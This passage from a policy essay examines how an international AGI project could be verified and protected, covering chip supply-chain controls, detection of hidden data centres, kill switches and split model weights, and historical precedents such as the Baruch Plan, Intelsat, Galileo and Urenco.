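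Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, which makes controlling the chips more practical. By comparison, each of the items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to an approved data centre, and that the parties could halt production altogether if this failed.

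Chips already in use are harder to control. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

Whoever controls the chip supply can also use it against rivals. Existing export restrictions have already strengthened China's drive to make its own chips, and a chip agreement that China didn't help to run would give it another reason. If China had its own complete supply chain, it would no longer lose much by leaving. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories couldn't make frontier AI chips today, but China could build its factories openly and refuse to admit inspectors.

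### Finding hidden programmes

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of hunting for rogue data centres, because the data centres would be hard to find. How hard depends on their size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what a satellite could see of sites with different numbers of H100s or their equivalent:

- A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of that size.
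- A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program written by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This was one small study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide those buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined government might be able to hide a site with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult.

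Whether a hidden site of that size matters depends on an agreement's limit on training compute. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that. 10,000 of them would then need about eight years to reach the 10²⁷ calculations in MacAskill's treaty, while 100,000 would need between nine and ten months. Other proposals set the limit as low as 10²⁴, which the smaller site could reach in three days. Today's detection methods therefore work best with a high limit. But as algorithms improve, a dangerous model will take less compute to train, so the limit will have to fall to stay useful.

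Some important research needs very little compute. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need a bigger site to learn which of its ideas work at scale.

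It would also need researchers, and Scher thinks the number who matter to frontier AI is in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to watch. He lists 28 ways of checking that nobody is doing forbidden research, from interviews and code reviews to sting operations. He gives high priority to whistleblowers, and his model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants could also receive asylum for themselves and their families.

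AI could undo much of this. If AI systems did most of the research, a secret project could copy them instead of hiring more researchers, and far fewer people would be in a position to reveal it. Scher notes that governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they could decently monitor people, but that helps only with the systems they know about.

Inspectors may also need to visit sites that a government hasn't declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any member country, and the host may not refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. A government that suspected a secret AI programme might also hesitate to demand an inspection, because finding nothing could damage the agreement.

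### Checking declared data centres

Known data centres pose a different problem, because inspectors can stand next to the chips without knowing what they are computing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification partly because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. However, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) warns that computing power has many more civilian uses than nuclear weapons materials do.

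The fullest survey of the options is a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 18 experts. It covers uses of thousands of chips for several months and describes six largely independent ways to check on them. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. They need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The other three depend on equipment:

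| Method | How it would work | Where it stood in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A chip keeps a protected record of what it has run | Limited mostly to single chips |
| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Designs on paper |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, and a trusted computer repeats part of the declared work to see if it matches | Early laboratory measurements |

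Baker and colleagues thought a cheat could probably get around all three technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. Work since then has advanced only in small steps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the protected computing built into current AI chips doesn't yet cover work spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Nvidia has said a later generation of chips will cover such work.

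*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a network tap called a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a data centre's traffic for later checking. It is meant to work even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. This matters because Chinese and American officials would each suspect the other side's monitoring device of spying. So far the device is a schematic design.

Researchers have begun testing whether sensors can verify how AI chips are being used. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses recordings of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws during training, everyday use and non-AI work. In some recordings, the researchers hid training inside declared everyday use, as a state might do to cheat. Measuring one chip in a laboratory is still far from monitoring 100,000 of them in a hostile government's data centre.

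If the checks don't work, inspectors can fall back on cutting the power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and a way for the treaty's executive council to disable chips remotely. It would require chips to stay off if inspectors couldn't be sure that they were being used within the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same fallback when they say that controlling known data centres is technically solvable. They may be right, since anyone can see when a data centre has no power. But shutdowns would be very expensive for a country whose banks and hospitals ran on those chips, and it would probably dispute each one.

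Remote shutdown would also give whoever controlled it great power over other countries' economies. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. This would reassure members, but a cheating state's friends could then protect it by refusing approval.

Stopping a violation matters as much as finding it. Suppose the state in the example knows that inspectors have an even chance of discovering its programme after it has spent the money, and that the other powers would then shut the programme down. If that happened, the state would have paid 15 and be left with 5, a net loss of 10. Even if it expected the joint project to break its promise, building would be worth 0.5 × 18.5 − 0.5 × 10 = 4.25, less than the 5 it would get by doing nothing. A fairly modest chance of discovery would therefore be enough to deter the state, provided that somebody really stopped the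 programme. That might take sanctions if the programme were in Brazil, but it could mean war if it were in the United States or China.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze this response or how the United States and China would each check that the other was policing its own companies. They also find that the eight proposals they compare focus most on controlling known chips and less on finding hidden ones.

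Governments are further behind than researchers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests that the September summit's modest results might be close to the most the US-China relationship could bear. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that even a purely American AGI project should develop verification technology and seek foreign partners in setting its standards. A government that had done this could at least offer its rival a deal if it decided that racing was too dangerous. Waiting for an agreement before developing the technology could leave too little time.

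### Kill switches and split weights

Inspections let members see what the host is doing, but they don't prevent it from seizing the project. MacAskill's kill switches and split weights are meant to prevent that. Leaders of every founding country would have access to the switches. If the encryption proved technically feasible, two thirds of the founding countries, or six of the nine, would have to agree to decrypt the weights.

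Splitting a secret in this way is an established technique in cryptography. A key can be divided so that any six of nine holders can rebuild it, while five together learn nothing about it. This would protect the stored weights from thieves as well as from the United States, since stealing one country's part would be useless. Theft is a serious danger. Belfield cites a RAND scale of five security levels, by which no AI company in 2024 had reached the third. That level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping the best state spies requires the fifth.

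But a model has to be decrypted to be used. Once six founders had approved a deployment, the weights would be running on thousands of chips, many of them in American buildings with American guards. Someone with access to those machines might copy the weights. Chips that kept the weights encrypted everywhere outside the processor would make this much harder, but they can't yet do so across a large cluster. The split therefore protects a stored model better than one in use.

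Kill switches have to work even when the host is trying to seize the project. An American government planning a seizure would look for the switches first, and could disconnect them before it announced anything. The other founders would have to notice in time and agree that it was a seizure rather than a fault. They could act faster if any one of them could shut down the whole project, but then even a small founder such as New Zealand could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions, and so could a hacker who got hold of one country's codes. Requiring several founders to act together would make a false alarm less likely, but also make it harder to respond quickly.

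Spreading the data centres across member countries helps protect the other members against the United States, which would have half of the computing power after a seizure instead of all of it. That might not be enough to train the next model as quickly, but it could easily be enough to run the one it had just taken. Spreading them also gives every other host a smaller temptation to break out, because a country such as Japan or Germany would have a large stock of the best chips on its territory, along with engineers who had worked on the project.

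A member that left without the weights would still keep what it had learned. The best protection against breakout is therefore probably to control the chips and give members more to lose by leaving. These measures also make each member more dependent on the others' good behaviour.

### Restricting only AI that does AI research

In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues for a narrower ban than the terms so far, which assume that a joint project must stop everyone else from building frontier AI. "Differential" development means speeding up some uses of a technology and holding back others. He worries most about AI that can do AI research, including machine-learning engineering and chip design, because it could set off an intelligence explosion and make a small lead overwhelming.

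Under this proposal, the international project would have a monopoly only on very large training runs aimed at producing AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or create something as dangerous as an engineered pathogen. Companies elsewhere could still train large models for uses such as medicine or education. MacAskill suggests two ways to set this up. One is the system of permission and oversight in his draft treaty. The other would let companies train what they liked but make it a crime if the resulting model could do AI research. He considers the permission system more restrictive but less risky.

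He also proposes that governments use grants, prizes or promises to buy to fund AI that helps people cope with rapid change. His examples include AI for forecasting, policy advice, moral reasoning and finding agreements that benefit both sides. He thinks the United States could even benefit if its rivals had some of these tools, since a treaty is easier to reach when both sides can see what they would gain.

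The narrower ban could weaken the incentive to race because outsiders would give up less. They would share in the medical and economic gains, grow richer, and have more to lose from a fight, which raises B in the decision rule. Companies should also find the ban easier to accept, since they could keep most of their business.

How well access to the project's AI would discourage an outsider from building its own depends on what the outsider is worried about. Brazil might be satisfied with excellent medical and scientific AI. China would get that too, but only the project would be allowed to use AI to automate AI research, which MacAskill expects to turn a small lead into a decisive one. A Chinese official who shared his view of AI research would conclude that this ban denied China what it needed to be safe. The proposal would reassure China more if the project also agreed not to automate its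 own research until the United States and China both consented, or if China were a full member.

The line would also be hard to police, but MacAskill expects so few companies to be able to afford training runs above the limit that inspectors could test each model several times during training, or work inside the company. A company that cheated would risk its whole business, and its managers could go to prison. He compares the ban to the law on fraud, which works even though it can't list every kind of fraud in advance.

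Fraud laws work because a state has authority over the people who break them. But a government that wanted its own automated AI researcher could tell its companies to build one and protect them from inspectors. AI research also overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that writes and tests complicated software for a bank already has many of the skills it would need to do the same for an AI laboratory, and software is one of the most profitable uses of AI. Banning every such model would sacrifice most of the advantages of a narrow rule, while allowing them might permit some that can already do AI research.

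MacAskill acknowledges that someone might give a permitted model forbidden skills through further training. That takes much less compute than building a model from scratch, so it could fall far below the limit. The draft treaty on superintelligence tries to address this by capping further training at 10²³ calculations, a tenth of its cap on building a new model. Enforcing a cap that low would require monitoring many more data centres, losing the advantage of having only a handful of companies to watch. In his introduction to the series, MacAskill says he is uncertain whether the idea is technically feasible.

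Even an imperfect line could be useful for a while. Inspectors might at least stop companies from openly running thousands of AI researchers on their largest clusters, and the delay would give governments more time to negotiate. The line would be much less useful against a state willing to cheat in secret.

### Who can promise to share after AGI exists

Once a project has built AGI, it may no longer need its partners' money, chips or researchers. In its note on world government, Forethought considers an intelligence explosion that leaves the first project far stronger than everyone else. The project could still hand power back by publishing its models or giving the weights to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

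A government could take over a company that became too powerful, but no higher authority could do the same to a government. Other countries could threaten it with war, or refuse to sell it the parts for new chips, unless it shared the weights. These threats would be weaker against a coalition of allies, which would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and possibly the entire chip supply chain. A coalition may therefore keep promises among its members, who can watch and obstruct one another, more reliably than promises to outsiders, who would have less power to enforce them.

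The founders could try to build the promise into the AGI. MacAskill's draft treaty would let them forbid the project from making a system loyal to any one country or person. If this worked, the system might refuse an American president's order to attack China. But China would have to believe that the project had trained the system this way, that the training had succeeded, and that the board wouldn't change the rules later. The treaty is also temporary, and countries in good standing would have no vote on what replaced it.

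Outsiders therefore have good reason to want some of their benefits early. Suppose the project gives the example state 20 of its promised 60 before AGI exists, in a form that nobody can take back, such as power stations or hospitals. If the project later breaks its promise, the state has 25 instead of 5. That is more than the 18.5 it could expect from building alone and forfeiting everything, so it would not build alone even if it was sure that the rest would never come. Any early benefit above 13.5 would be enough. The state could still take the early benefits and then start a programme, so the project would have to spread them out and stop providing them if inspectors found a programme.

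A country with little chance of winning the race would want little in return for not building alone. China would want much more, and the things it would value most, such as advanced chips and a copy of the weights, would also help it most if it decided to race after all.

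## What happened when earlier strategic technologies were shared or kept national

Governments have chosen before between sharing a strategic technology and keeping it national. In each case it matters who took part, who was excluded, who later built their own, and whether they did so because they were excluded. That motive is the hardest to establish, because a state that built its own system after being refused may have planned to build it anyway.

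### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain began a serious atomic bomb programme before the United States did. In July 1941 the government's Maud Committee judged a uranium bomb practicable and urged that the work continue with the highest priority. A year later Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, advised Churchill that the project was so large and costly that Britain had to move its design work and staff to the United States. The British Academy's *Chronology* of Britain's nuclear decisions records that the first members of a British team of 19 reached Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in December 1943.

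Britain gave up an independent programme for a share in a joint one, and on paper it got good terms. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against the other, use it against anyone else without the other's consent, or pass information about it to others unless both agreed. The Americans ran the project, but they formally needed Britain's consent to drop the bomb on Japan, which Churchill gave on 1 July 1945. In September 1944 the two leaders had also agreed to continue full collaboration after the war unless both decided to end it.

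In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes how the United States and Britain then disagreed over what this meant. Prime Minister Clement Attlee thought it entitled Britain to help with its own atomic plants, since Britain had given up its work at home during the war. President Truman replied that he had meant only basic science. American officials also disliked the idea of plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain, and worried that a new agreement would upset talks at the United Nations on controlling atomic energy. In August 1946, less than a year after the statement, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned the transfer of nuclear information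 to any other country, with penalties that, Brown notes, included death.

Britain began preparing to produce plutonium before the McMahon Act ended the collaboration, so its independent programme was not simply a response to exclusion. In August 1945 Attlee told ministers that Britain's answer to an atomic attack on London would be to destroy another great city in return. Brown dates British contingency plans for producing plutonium to that September, and a cabinet committee authorised a reactor to make it in December, eight months before the Act. Attlee and five other ministers secretly authorised work on a bomb in January 1947. The UK Government's *The History of the UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme* places this decision after the Act had ended the collaboration.

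Britain built plutonium reactors partly because it couldn't rely on American help. According to Arneson, its announcement that it would build them in turn made the Americans question how much they should share. The British reactors were part of the reason the Americans withheld help.

British ministers had several other motives. According to the UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), Britain was worried about the Soviet Union, and NATO's mutual defence arrangements were still more than two years away. Ministers also hoped nuclear research would help industry recover, and they wanted to be independent. Prestige mattered too. In October 1946, two economic ministers objected that Britain couldn't afford £30–40 million for a uranium plant, but the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, insisted on a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

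In the decision rule, Britain's second-place payoff was already low in 1945, because no treaty obliged America to defend Britain. The McMahon Act lowered that payoff further and raised the cost of a British programme, since British engineers had to work out for themselves what the Americans already knew. Britain already had the idea of building its own bomb, but the Act probably made one look more necessary.

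Britain's one useful bargaining tool was uranium ore. From July 1946 Britain and the United States split new supplies equally, so ore piled up in Britain while American plants ran short. In January 1948 Britain accepted a smaller share in return for information in nine areas, though the Americans gave less than it wanted. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and a thermonuclear device in May 1957. President Eisenhower agreed to restore nuclear sharing that October, and Congress changed the law in 1958. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, three weeks before Eisenhower's decision, also gave him a reason to want capable allies. Still, an ally shut out of an AGI project today could easily conclude that it should try to gain entry by showing it can build the technology alone.

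### The Soviet bomb

Britain and America kept the atomic bomb project secret from the Soviet Union, their wartime ally. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about it and begin negotiating international control before the bomb was ready. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that his appeal mainly led Roosevelt to think Bohr might be a security risk. The two leaders made no early offer, so nobody knows how Stalin would have responded to one.

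The Soviet Union had its own bomb programme during the war, and Stalin turned it into a crash programme in August 1945, after Hiroshima. The American bomb influenced that decision more than his exclusion from the Manhattan Project did. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko said 40 years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give up the American one.

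Espionage made the Soviet programme faster. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviets, came to Los Alamos with the team from Britain, the junior partner in the project. But Americans at Los Alamos, such as Theodore Hall, also spied for Moscow, so a purely American project would have leaked too. The Soviets also used published information. In August 1945 the American government released the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history of the project, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had supported publication to justify the project's cost and to mark the limit of what could be made public. He wrongly believed that the report would be of little use to the Soviets.

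Even with the secrets it had, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors and factories to make a bomb. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimates that its programme cost more than the American one. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American wartime science, had predicted in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Most officials expected the monopoly to last much longer, partly because they thought the Soviets lacked good uranium.

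The Manhattan Project grew out of its scientists' mistaken fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Germany decided against a full-scale programme in 1942. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project when he learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. The others carried on, and their success sped up the Soviet programme.

While America had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, generals including Curtis LeMay argued for using force to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted America to threaten war. In this case the leader considered attacking the laggard, whereas modern writers on AI sabotage usually imagine the laggard attacking the leader. Zaidi and Dafoe think that public weariness with war, confidence in the American lead and ignorance of Soviet progress held Washington back. They suggest that credible news of Soviet progress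 might have led to war. Openness between rivals could therefore have been dangerous without an agreement about what each side would do with the information.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for a joint AGI project between rivals is the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international ownership. Consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted the original version, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would be too weak, so they proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and do all the dangerous work itself, including weapons research. Countries could run ordinary power stations under licence.

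The authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance". If the arrangement collapsed, each country could seize what was on its territory, and none would start far ahead. Plans to spread an AGI project's data centres among its members follow similar reasoning. The consultants also relied on the mistaken belief that the authority could treat nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb.

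Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the original report had deliberately left out punishments because they would have suggested distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and an end to the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

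The order of the steps put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. It would reveal its uranium deposits and the state of its research early on, while America would hand over its bombs last and could keep making them until then. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because America could have withdrawn after the survey, having given up very little. Inspections might also have revealed targets for American bombers.

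Gromyko replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviets weren't secretly building some. Each government wanted the other to give up its protection first.

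The public argument was mostly about the veto. The United States argued in a memorandum that controls would be useless if a violator could veto its own punishment, according to a July 1946 newspaper report in Papers Past. Gromyko answered that abolishing the veto would undermine the great-power unanimity on which the Security Council depended, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Critics in Washington pointed out that the dispute hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by war, whatever the voting rules. But Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he had little room to compromise.

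In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

Documents from Stalin's files show that he was more flexible in public than in private. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes how the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, persuaded Stalin in November 1946 to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies. A scientific adviser had warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. But the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb had already been running for over a year, and Holloway sees no proof in the documents that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or desirable.

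Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy, for several reasons. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Many American officials valued the monopoly and weren't very worried about an arms race, and Stalin doesn't seem to have feared one either. Neither government thought the shared harm from racing outweighed the advantage of moving first, so more trust alone might not have saved the plan. Both kept building during the talks. The number of atomic and hydrogen bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

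Zaidi and Dafoe think rough equality between the two powers in both nuclear and conventional forces is one of the few changes that might have made a deal possible. That fits the earlier calculation that a larger American lead makes a joint project harder to arrange. But the Baruch Plan can't show whether shared ownership would have ended the race, because the authority never existed.

### Intelsat

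The Intelsat satellite consortium inspired MacAskill's plan for AGI. The United States was well ahead in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have set up a system alone. It chose to work with partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and because a private monopoly under the telephone company AT&T would probably have ignored poor countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's terms.

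The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat, the communications satellite organisation, in August 1964. Votes depended on expected use of the satellite system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. Its share would fall as more countries joined, but never below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support. If the members couldn't agree on some of these matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

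Members of Intelsat, the international satellite communications organization, paid for its system and got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to its inventions and technical data. They could also own their ground stations, and their companies could compete for contracts on price and quality. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and the system reached every inhabited continent in time for the moon landing in 1969.

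The allies had accepted American control partly because the agreements were temporary. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans would be able to ask for more later. They did, and under the permanent agreements of 1973 the American vote could not exceed 40 per cent, and an American company gave up management of the system over the following years. An AGI project might not repeat this, because a leader that expected its advantage to grow would have less reason to promise a renegotiation or to honour one.

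The Soviet Union took no part in founding Intelsat. The United States kept the negotiations out of the United Nations because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them and that poorer countries would demand equal votes. The permanent agreements were open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, so the Soviet Union could have joined later, on terms that US allies had already settled. Instead, in 1971 it launched its own system, Intersputnik, which stayed small. Forethought points out that most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic, which gave the Soviet Union little commercial reason to build a world network.

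Members of Intelsat built rival systems too. In the 1960s the Europeans considered threatening to set up their own, but they lacked the technology and decided to negotiate. By the 1980s European and Arab states had regional networks competing with Intelsat. They built these because they could now afford systems that suited their own needs, not because they had been excluded from Intelsat.

Rockets are a better example of a restriction that encouraged independence. European countries belonged to Intelsat, the shared satellite system, but still depended on the United States for launches. The United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if its owners didn't use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. France used the dispute to argue for a European launcher, and the first Ariane rocket flew in 1979.

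Intelsat succeeded in keeping most international satellite traffic in one system for more than a decade. But armed forces ran separate satellites, and no country expected to lose a war because another owned the telephone network. Intelsat helped to settle a race that was mainly for customers and prestige.

### China in and out of Galileo

Satellite navigation had more military importance. The American armed forces control GPS, and until 2000 they deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate. European governments used GPS for free and most were American allies, yet they decided to build their own system, Galileo, under civilian control. They didn't want to depend on a service that another government could degrade or switch off.

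China joined Galileo in 2003 and pledged €200 million. It got a seat on the body that managed development, and Chinese companies worked on parts of the project, but the European Union kept the encrypted government signal to itself. At the end of 2006 the EU replaced the management body with one for its own members, and China lost its seat. The EU then took over the funding and reserved the main contracts for European companies.

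The Chinese government's own dates suggest that Europe did not turn a partner into a competitor, because China was already developing BeiDou while it was a partner in Galileo. China began the first BeiDou system in 1994 and launched two satellites for it in 2000. It started work on the second generation in 2004, when it was still a partner in Galileo. BeiDou began serving the Asia-Pacific region in 2012 and the whole world in 2020.

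Europe's treatment of China may have strengthened the case for expanding BeiDou into a global system, and losing its seat must have shown China how little influence it had. But Beijing had never relied on Galileo alone. Its armed forces would always have wanted a signal that no foreigner could turn off, which the partnership never offered. A state with second-class access to a joint project had good reason to keep an alternative, and China had the money and engineers to do so.

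### Two space stations

In 1993 Russia, a former rival of the United States in space, gave up its plans for a separate station, Mir-2, and accepted an invitation to join the American-led International Space Station. The module it had meant for the core of Mir-2 became part of the shared station. The United States wanted Russian experience and also hoped to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to hostile countries. Russia was very short of money after the Soviet collapse and might never have finished Mir-2.

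The partners in the International Space Station kept running it together even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They depend on each other, since Russian equipment helps keep the station in orbit and the American side supplies much of the electricity. Russia has nonetheless announced plans for a station of its own.

China never became a partner in the International Space Station, though a Chinese official said in 2007 that the country hoped to take part. American politicians worried that cooperation would help China's missile programme, and in 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special permission. China launched the core of its own station, Tiangong, in 2021 and finished its basic three-module structure in 2022.

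As with BeiDou, China planned its own space station before it was excluded. Its leadership approved a crewed space programme in 1992, with a permanent station as the last stage, six years before the partners signed the present space station agreement and nearly two decades before the NASA ban. If China wanted to show it could run a station by itself, it might have built Tiangong even as a partner. The ban makes it impossible to know whether China would otherwise have settled for a smaller or later station.

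### Urenco and the Pakistani bomb

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty in 1970 to enrich uranium together using centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that increase the share of uranium that splits easily. The same machines can make slightly enriched uranium for power stations and highly enriched uranium for bombs. Urenco, the company that grew out of the treaty, still supplies nuclear fuel. Neither West Germany nor the Netherlands used what it learned there to build a bomb, though both also had American protection through NATO and had accepted legal bans on nuclear weapons.

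The technology leaked through one of the project's subcontractors, a Dutch laboratory where Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in 1972. He helped translate German centrifuge designs in 1974 and left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and information about suppliers. Pakistan based its enrichment plant on these designs and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

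Being outside Urenco doesn't explain why Pakistan wanted a bomb. Its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, launched the weapons programme in January 1972, weeks after India had defeated Pakistan in a war, and India's nuclear test in 1974 made the programme more urgent. In the decision rule, the theft from Urenco lowered Pakistan's cost and raised its chance of success, but it didn't make the programme more desirable.

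Each country in a joint project has to trust its partners' contractors as well as its own. The Dutch authorities had reasons to suspect Khan before he left, but Britain and West Germany depended on them to act. The security failure in the Netherlands exposed designs from another member country.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who took part | Whom it left out | Who built independently | Was exclusion the reason? |
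|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | The United States, with Britain and Canada during the war | The Soviet Union, then Britain from 1946 | The Soviet Union and Britain | Partly for Britain, which had already begun; little evidence for the Soviet Union |
| Baruch Plan | Nobody, since it never began | Nobody | Both powers continued | No |
| Intelsat | The United States and allies, later many others | The Soviet Union at the founding | The Soviet Union, then some members | Doubtful, since the Soviet Union could have joined later |
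| Galileo | EU states, with China as a limited partner for a few years | China, from the end of 2006 | China | At most partly; BeiDou came first |
| International Space Station | The United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada | China | China | At most partly; China already planned a station |
| Urenco | Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands | Pakistan, among many others | Pakistan | No; India was the reason |

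None of these cases shows exclusion creating an independent programme from nothing. Britain after 1946 and China in space come closest, but both had begun or planned their own work before they were excluded. Exclusion seems to have removed an alternative to a national programme and given more influence to officials who already wanted independence.

Sharing stopped some independent programmes for a time. Britain moved its bomb work to America during the war, the Europeans dropped the idea of a rival satellite network in the 1960s, and Russia put Mir-2 into a shared station. Each lacked the money or technology to do well alone. Britain and the Europeans built their own systems once they could, even though the Europeans still belonged to Intelsat. China had enough resources to carry on with BeiDou while it was a partner in Galileo. The record therefore supports the view that a joint project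 can hold back a state that would face a low chance of success or a high cost on its own. It gives much less reason to expect that a joint project would hold back a strong rival that has little control over it.

Six cases are very few, and they weren't chosen at random. Writers on AI choose the precedents that bear on their proposals, and can draw different lessons from the same one. Forethought, for instance, studied Intelsat to see how a multilateral AGI project might work. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, takes the Baruch Plan as evidence in *Cold War to Code War* that countries resist giving up sovereignty, and wants agreements designed to make it easier for them to do so. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests instead that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

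The choice of cases also exaggerates the effect of exclusion. Most countries had no part in the Manhattan Project and never built a bomb, and most countries outside the International Space Station have no station of their own. Historians write about China and Britain because they built their own. A fair test would also count the states that did not take part and built nothing. It would probably show that wealth, technical skill and having enemies predict an independent programme better than exclusion does.

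Countries have also shared projects successfully most often when the stakes were lower. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) compares the annual costs of large projects. CERN's main particle collider cost about $475 million a year to build, and the International Space Station $11–15 billion a year. Several countries shared these two projects. The United States paid for nearly all of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which were more urgent and, at their peaks, cost far more relative to the size of the American economy. Levin and Maas warn that governments might cooperate on AI while AGI seems distant but stop as soon as they think a huge, rapid effort could reach it.

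AI differs from all these technologies in ways that affect a rival's choice. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas companies own most leading AI systems and would have to give them up or work under contract. AI is also far easier to copy. The Soviet Union and Pakistan needed years of construction to use what their spies had stolen, but a state that copied an AGI's weights and had enough chips could run it almost at once.

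A country that acquired nuclear weapons late could also become fairly safe because, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, extra bombs add little once a country can strike back after any attack. But they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful, so a state that came second might never feel secure with a less capable system than the winner's.

Earlier rivals also had longer to decide. Britain tested a bomb nearly six years after deciding to make one, and Intelsat's members waited nine years for better terms. In AI, China has recently trailed America by months. If progress near AGI were much faster, a government that waited to see how the project treated outsiders might have no time left to build its own AGI. It would therefore have more reason than Britain or China had in the earlier cases to start before anyone shut it out.
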